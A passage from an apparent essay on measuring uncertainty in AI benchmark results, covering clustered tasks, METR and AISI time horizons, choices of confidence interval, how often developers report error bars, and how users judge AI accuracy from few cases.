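where B is the variance between tasks in the true success rate, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) More runs reduce only the second term, but more tasks reduce both.

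Suppose a model always solves a third of tasks, never solves another third, and solves each of the rest half the time. Its overall success rate is 50%, B is 1/6 and W is 1/12. The table shows three ways to use 60 runs.

| Design | Standard error as an estimate for all such tasks |
|---|---|
| 60 tasks, one run each | 6 points |
| 10 tasks, six runs each | 13 points |
| 1 task, 60 runs | 41 points |

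Someone who treated the 60 runs as 60 independent results would report an error of at most about 6 points in every case. Even with unlimited runs of the same ten tasks, the error in estimating performance on tasks in general would be 13 points. For estimating performance on only those ten tasks, six runs of each give an error of about 4 points.

Tasks can also come in related groups. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 problems from it and compared a small model's scores. When the problems came from 100 different templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, it was 9.2 points, because a model that can solve one variant can usually solve the others. The ordinary 95% interval was about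 13.5 points wide in both cases, but it contained the correct score 99% of the time with 100 templates and only 51% of the time with 10.

Real coding tasks from the same software project have less in common. Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two projects give about as much information as 26 tasks picked at random from the whole benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).

Miller found a similar problem with reading tests that have several questions about the same passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error for Anthropic's models on one such test, DROP.

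When an AI system is compared with people, the people are also a sample. In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a test of reasoning with 37 questions, the best estimate placed GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance. After allowing for variation between runs, between questions and between the five people sampled, the researchers were 95% confident only that it was at the 86th percentile or higher. The small samples of questions and people contributed about equally to the uncertainty, and variation between runs contributed less.

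### When a test has few long tasks

METR summarises each model's results as a time horizon. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that relates this time to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, so METR had little evidence about where the model starts to fail. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

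This figure estimates how hard a software task can be before the model fails half the time, across a range of tasks. That is different from what the 3 successes in 10 measure. The figure doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 16 hours, or that it would finish half of AISI's simulated attacks.

AISI had the same difficulty with its own time horizons for short, self-contained cyber tasks. Only six of these tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Even if the six were a random sample, this result would be compatible with failure on up to 39% of such tasks, by the calculation used above for a clean record. AISI works out its intervals by resampling, which means repeatedly drawing from the tasks and runs it already has and recalculating the result. This is a reasonable way to estimate sampling variation, but resampling six tasks that a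 model always solves cannot show what kind of long task it would fail.

Evidence from many models can be stronger than the evidence about any one of them. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of the best models had been doubling every 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded this trend, but AISI says it is unclear whether they represent a new one.

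### Choosing a method

Miller's basic recommendation is to print the number of questions and the standard error next to every score. He calculates 95% intervals from the standard error in the usual way. This relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results varies roughly in a bell curve. (It is the "CLT" in the title of the article by Bowyer and colleagues.)

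Bowyer and colleagues show that the method fails on small tests. In simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The failure is most obvious when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, because the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width. The table compares four methods on tests with ten attempts.

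| Method | 3 successes in 10 | 0 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 2% to 58% | 0% to 0% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 7% to 65% | 0% to 31% |
| Wilson | 11% to 60% | 0% to 28% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely at first | 11% to 61% | 0% to 28% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. All three are much better than the usual formula, which would imply that a model that failed all ten trials is certain to fail every time. The exact interval is still a reasonable choice for someone who wants to avoid understating the uncertainty.

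In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also used simulations to compare methods for tests with fewer than 100 items. Like Bowyer and colleagues, he warns against intervals based on resampling at these sizes. His software reports no statistics below 15 items, so it would give no interval for AISI's ten attempts. This cutoff is cautious and based only loosely on his simulations. But an exact interval is valid for any number of independent attempts, and a reader who sees "6 of 10" without an interval may trust the result more than a reader who sees "26% to 88%".

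Miller recommends comparing models on the same questions and analysing the difference in their scores on each one. If the same questions are hard for both models, much of the variation cancels out. In his worked example, a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores reduces the variance of the difference by a third. He also recommends calculating how many questions a test needs before running it. Under his assumptions, a test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points.

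A test with only a few groups of related tasks provides little information about how much the groups differ. Qiu estimates this from earlier results on other questions and uses the estimate to widen the interval. For the sets with 10 templates, the widening factor was about 2.8, and the wider intervals contained the correct score at least 93% of the time. The correction worked less well for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where the intervals contained the correct figure as little as 76% of the time.

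None of these intervals corrects for bad grading. Many tests use a language model to grade the answers, and if it gives higher grades to long or confident ones, grading more answers will not remove the bias. Arawjo recommends having people grade some of the same answers, using their grades to estimate the bias, and widening the interval to reflect the uncertainty in that estimate.

### How often do developers report uncertainty?

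*Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks for language models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI testing, reports that only 16% of these articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The articles date from 2018 to 2024, so practice may have improved since. A narrower review of fairness tests in hiring, *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), found that 21 of 28 reported results had no measure of variability.

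There is less evidence about the reports that developers publish with their models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of these reports with a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included labelled confidence intervals. Developers gave different details even when they used versions of the same test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 180 cases in which a developer and an outside evaluator both reported a model's result on the same benchmark. The comparison did not cover confidence intervals, but it found that developers supplied none of the basic details needed to reproduce the result and outside evaluators supplied about 17% of them.

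Error bars can mislead readers if they aren't explained. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo observes that leading developers increasingly print error bars but usually extend them by one standard error and often leave them unlabelled. Bars of that length contain the true score only about 68% of the time. If two such bars just touch, the p value for the difference is about 0.16, but many readers would take a small gap between them as proof that one model is better. METR's were the only 95% intervals he had come across in such reports, though this is his impression and not a systematic count.

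### Trust after a few observations

Ordinary users also form opinions of an AI system from a few successes and failures. In the speed-dating experiment by Yin and colleagues, a model's stated accuracy influenced people much less after they learned that the model had been right on 16 of the first 20 cases. An exact confidence interval for 16 out of 20 runs from 56% to 94%, which includes three of the four stated accuracies (60%, 70% and 90%) and only just excludes the fourth (95%). Twenty cases were therefore weak grounds for abandoning a figure based on a large test.

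Belief in the law of small numbers could explain this result, but there are other explanations. Participants may have doubted the stated figure, or thought that the cases they had just seen were a better guide to the next ones. They also all saw the same number of cases, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have given more weight to 160 correct answers out of 200 than to 16 out of 20. To find out, researchers would have to keep the share of correct answers fixed, vary the number of cases, and compare the change in people's trust with the change Bayes' rule prescribes.

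In an experiment by Esponda and colleagues that did not involve AI, people who ignored the base rate often stopped looking at outcomes before they had seen enough to correct themselves. Users who think they already understand an AI system might also stop checking it too soon.

The claim that professional evaluators read too much into small AI tests is an inference from older studies of other groups, chiefly the 1969 survey of psychologists. The inference is plausible because evaluators and psychologists both know some statistics and often have to work with small samples. But we can't tell from a missing interval in a published report what its writers believed, since they may have understood the uncertainty and left it out. AISI gave no interval for the first version's 3 successes in 10 or the newer version's 6, though in its May post it warned readers about its small number of long tasks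 and said that no single benchmark result was a precise measure of what AI can do.
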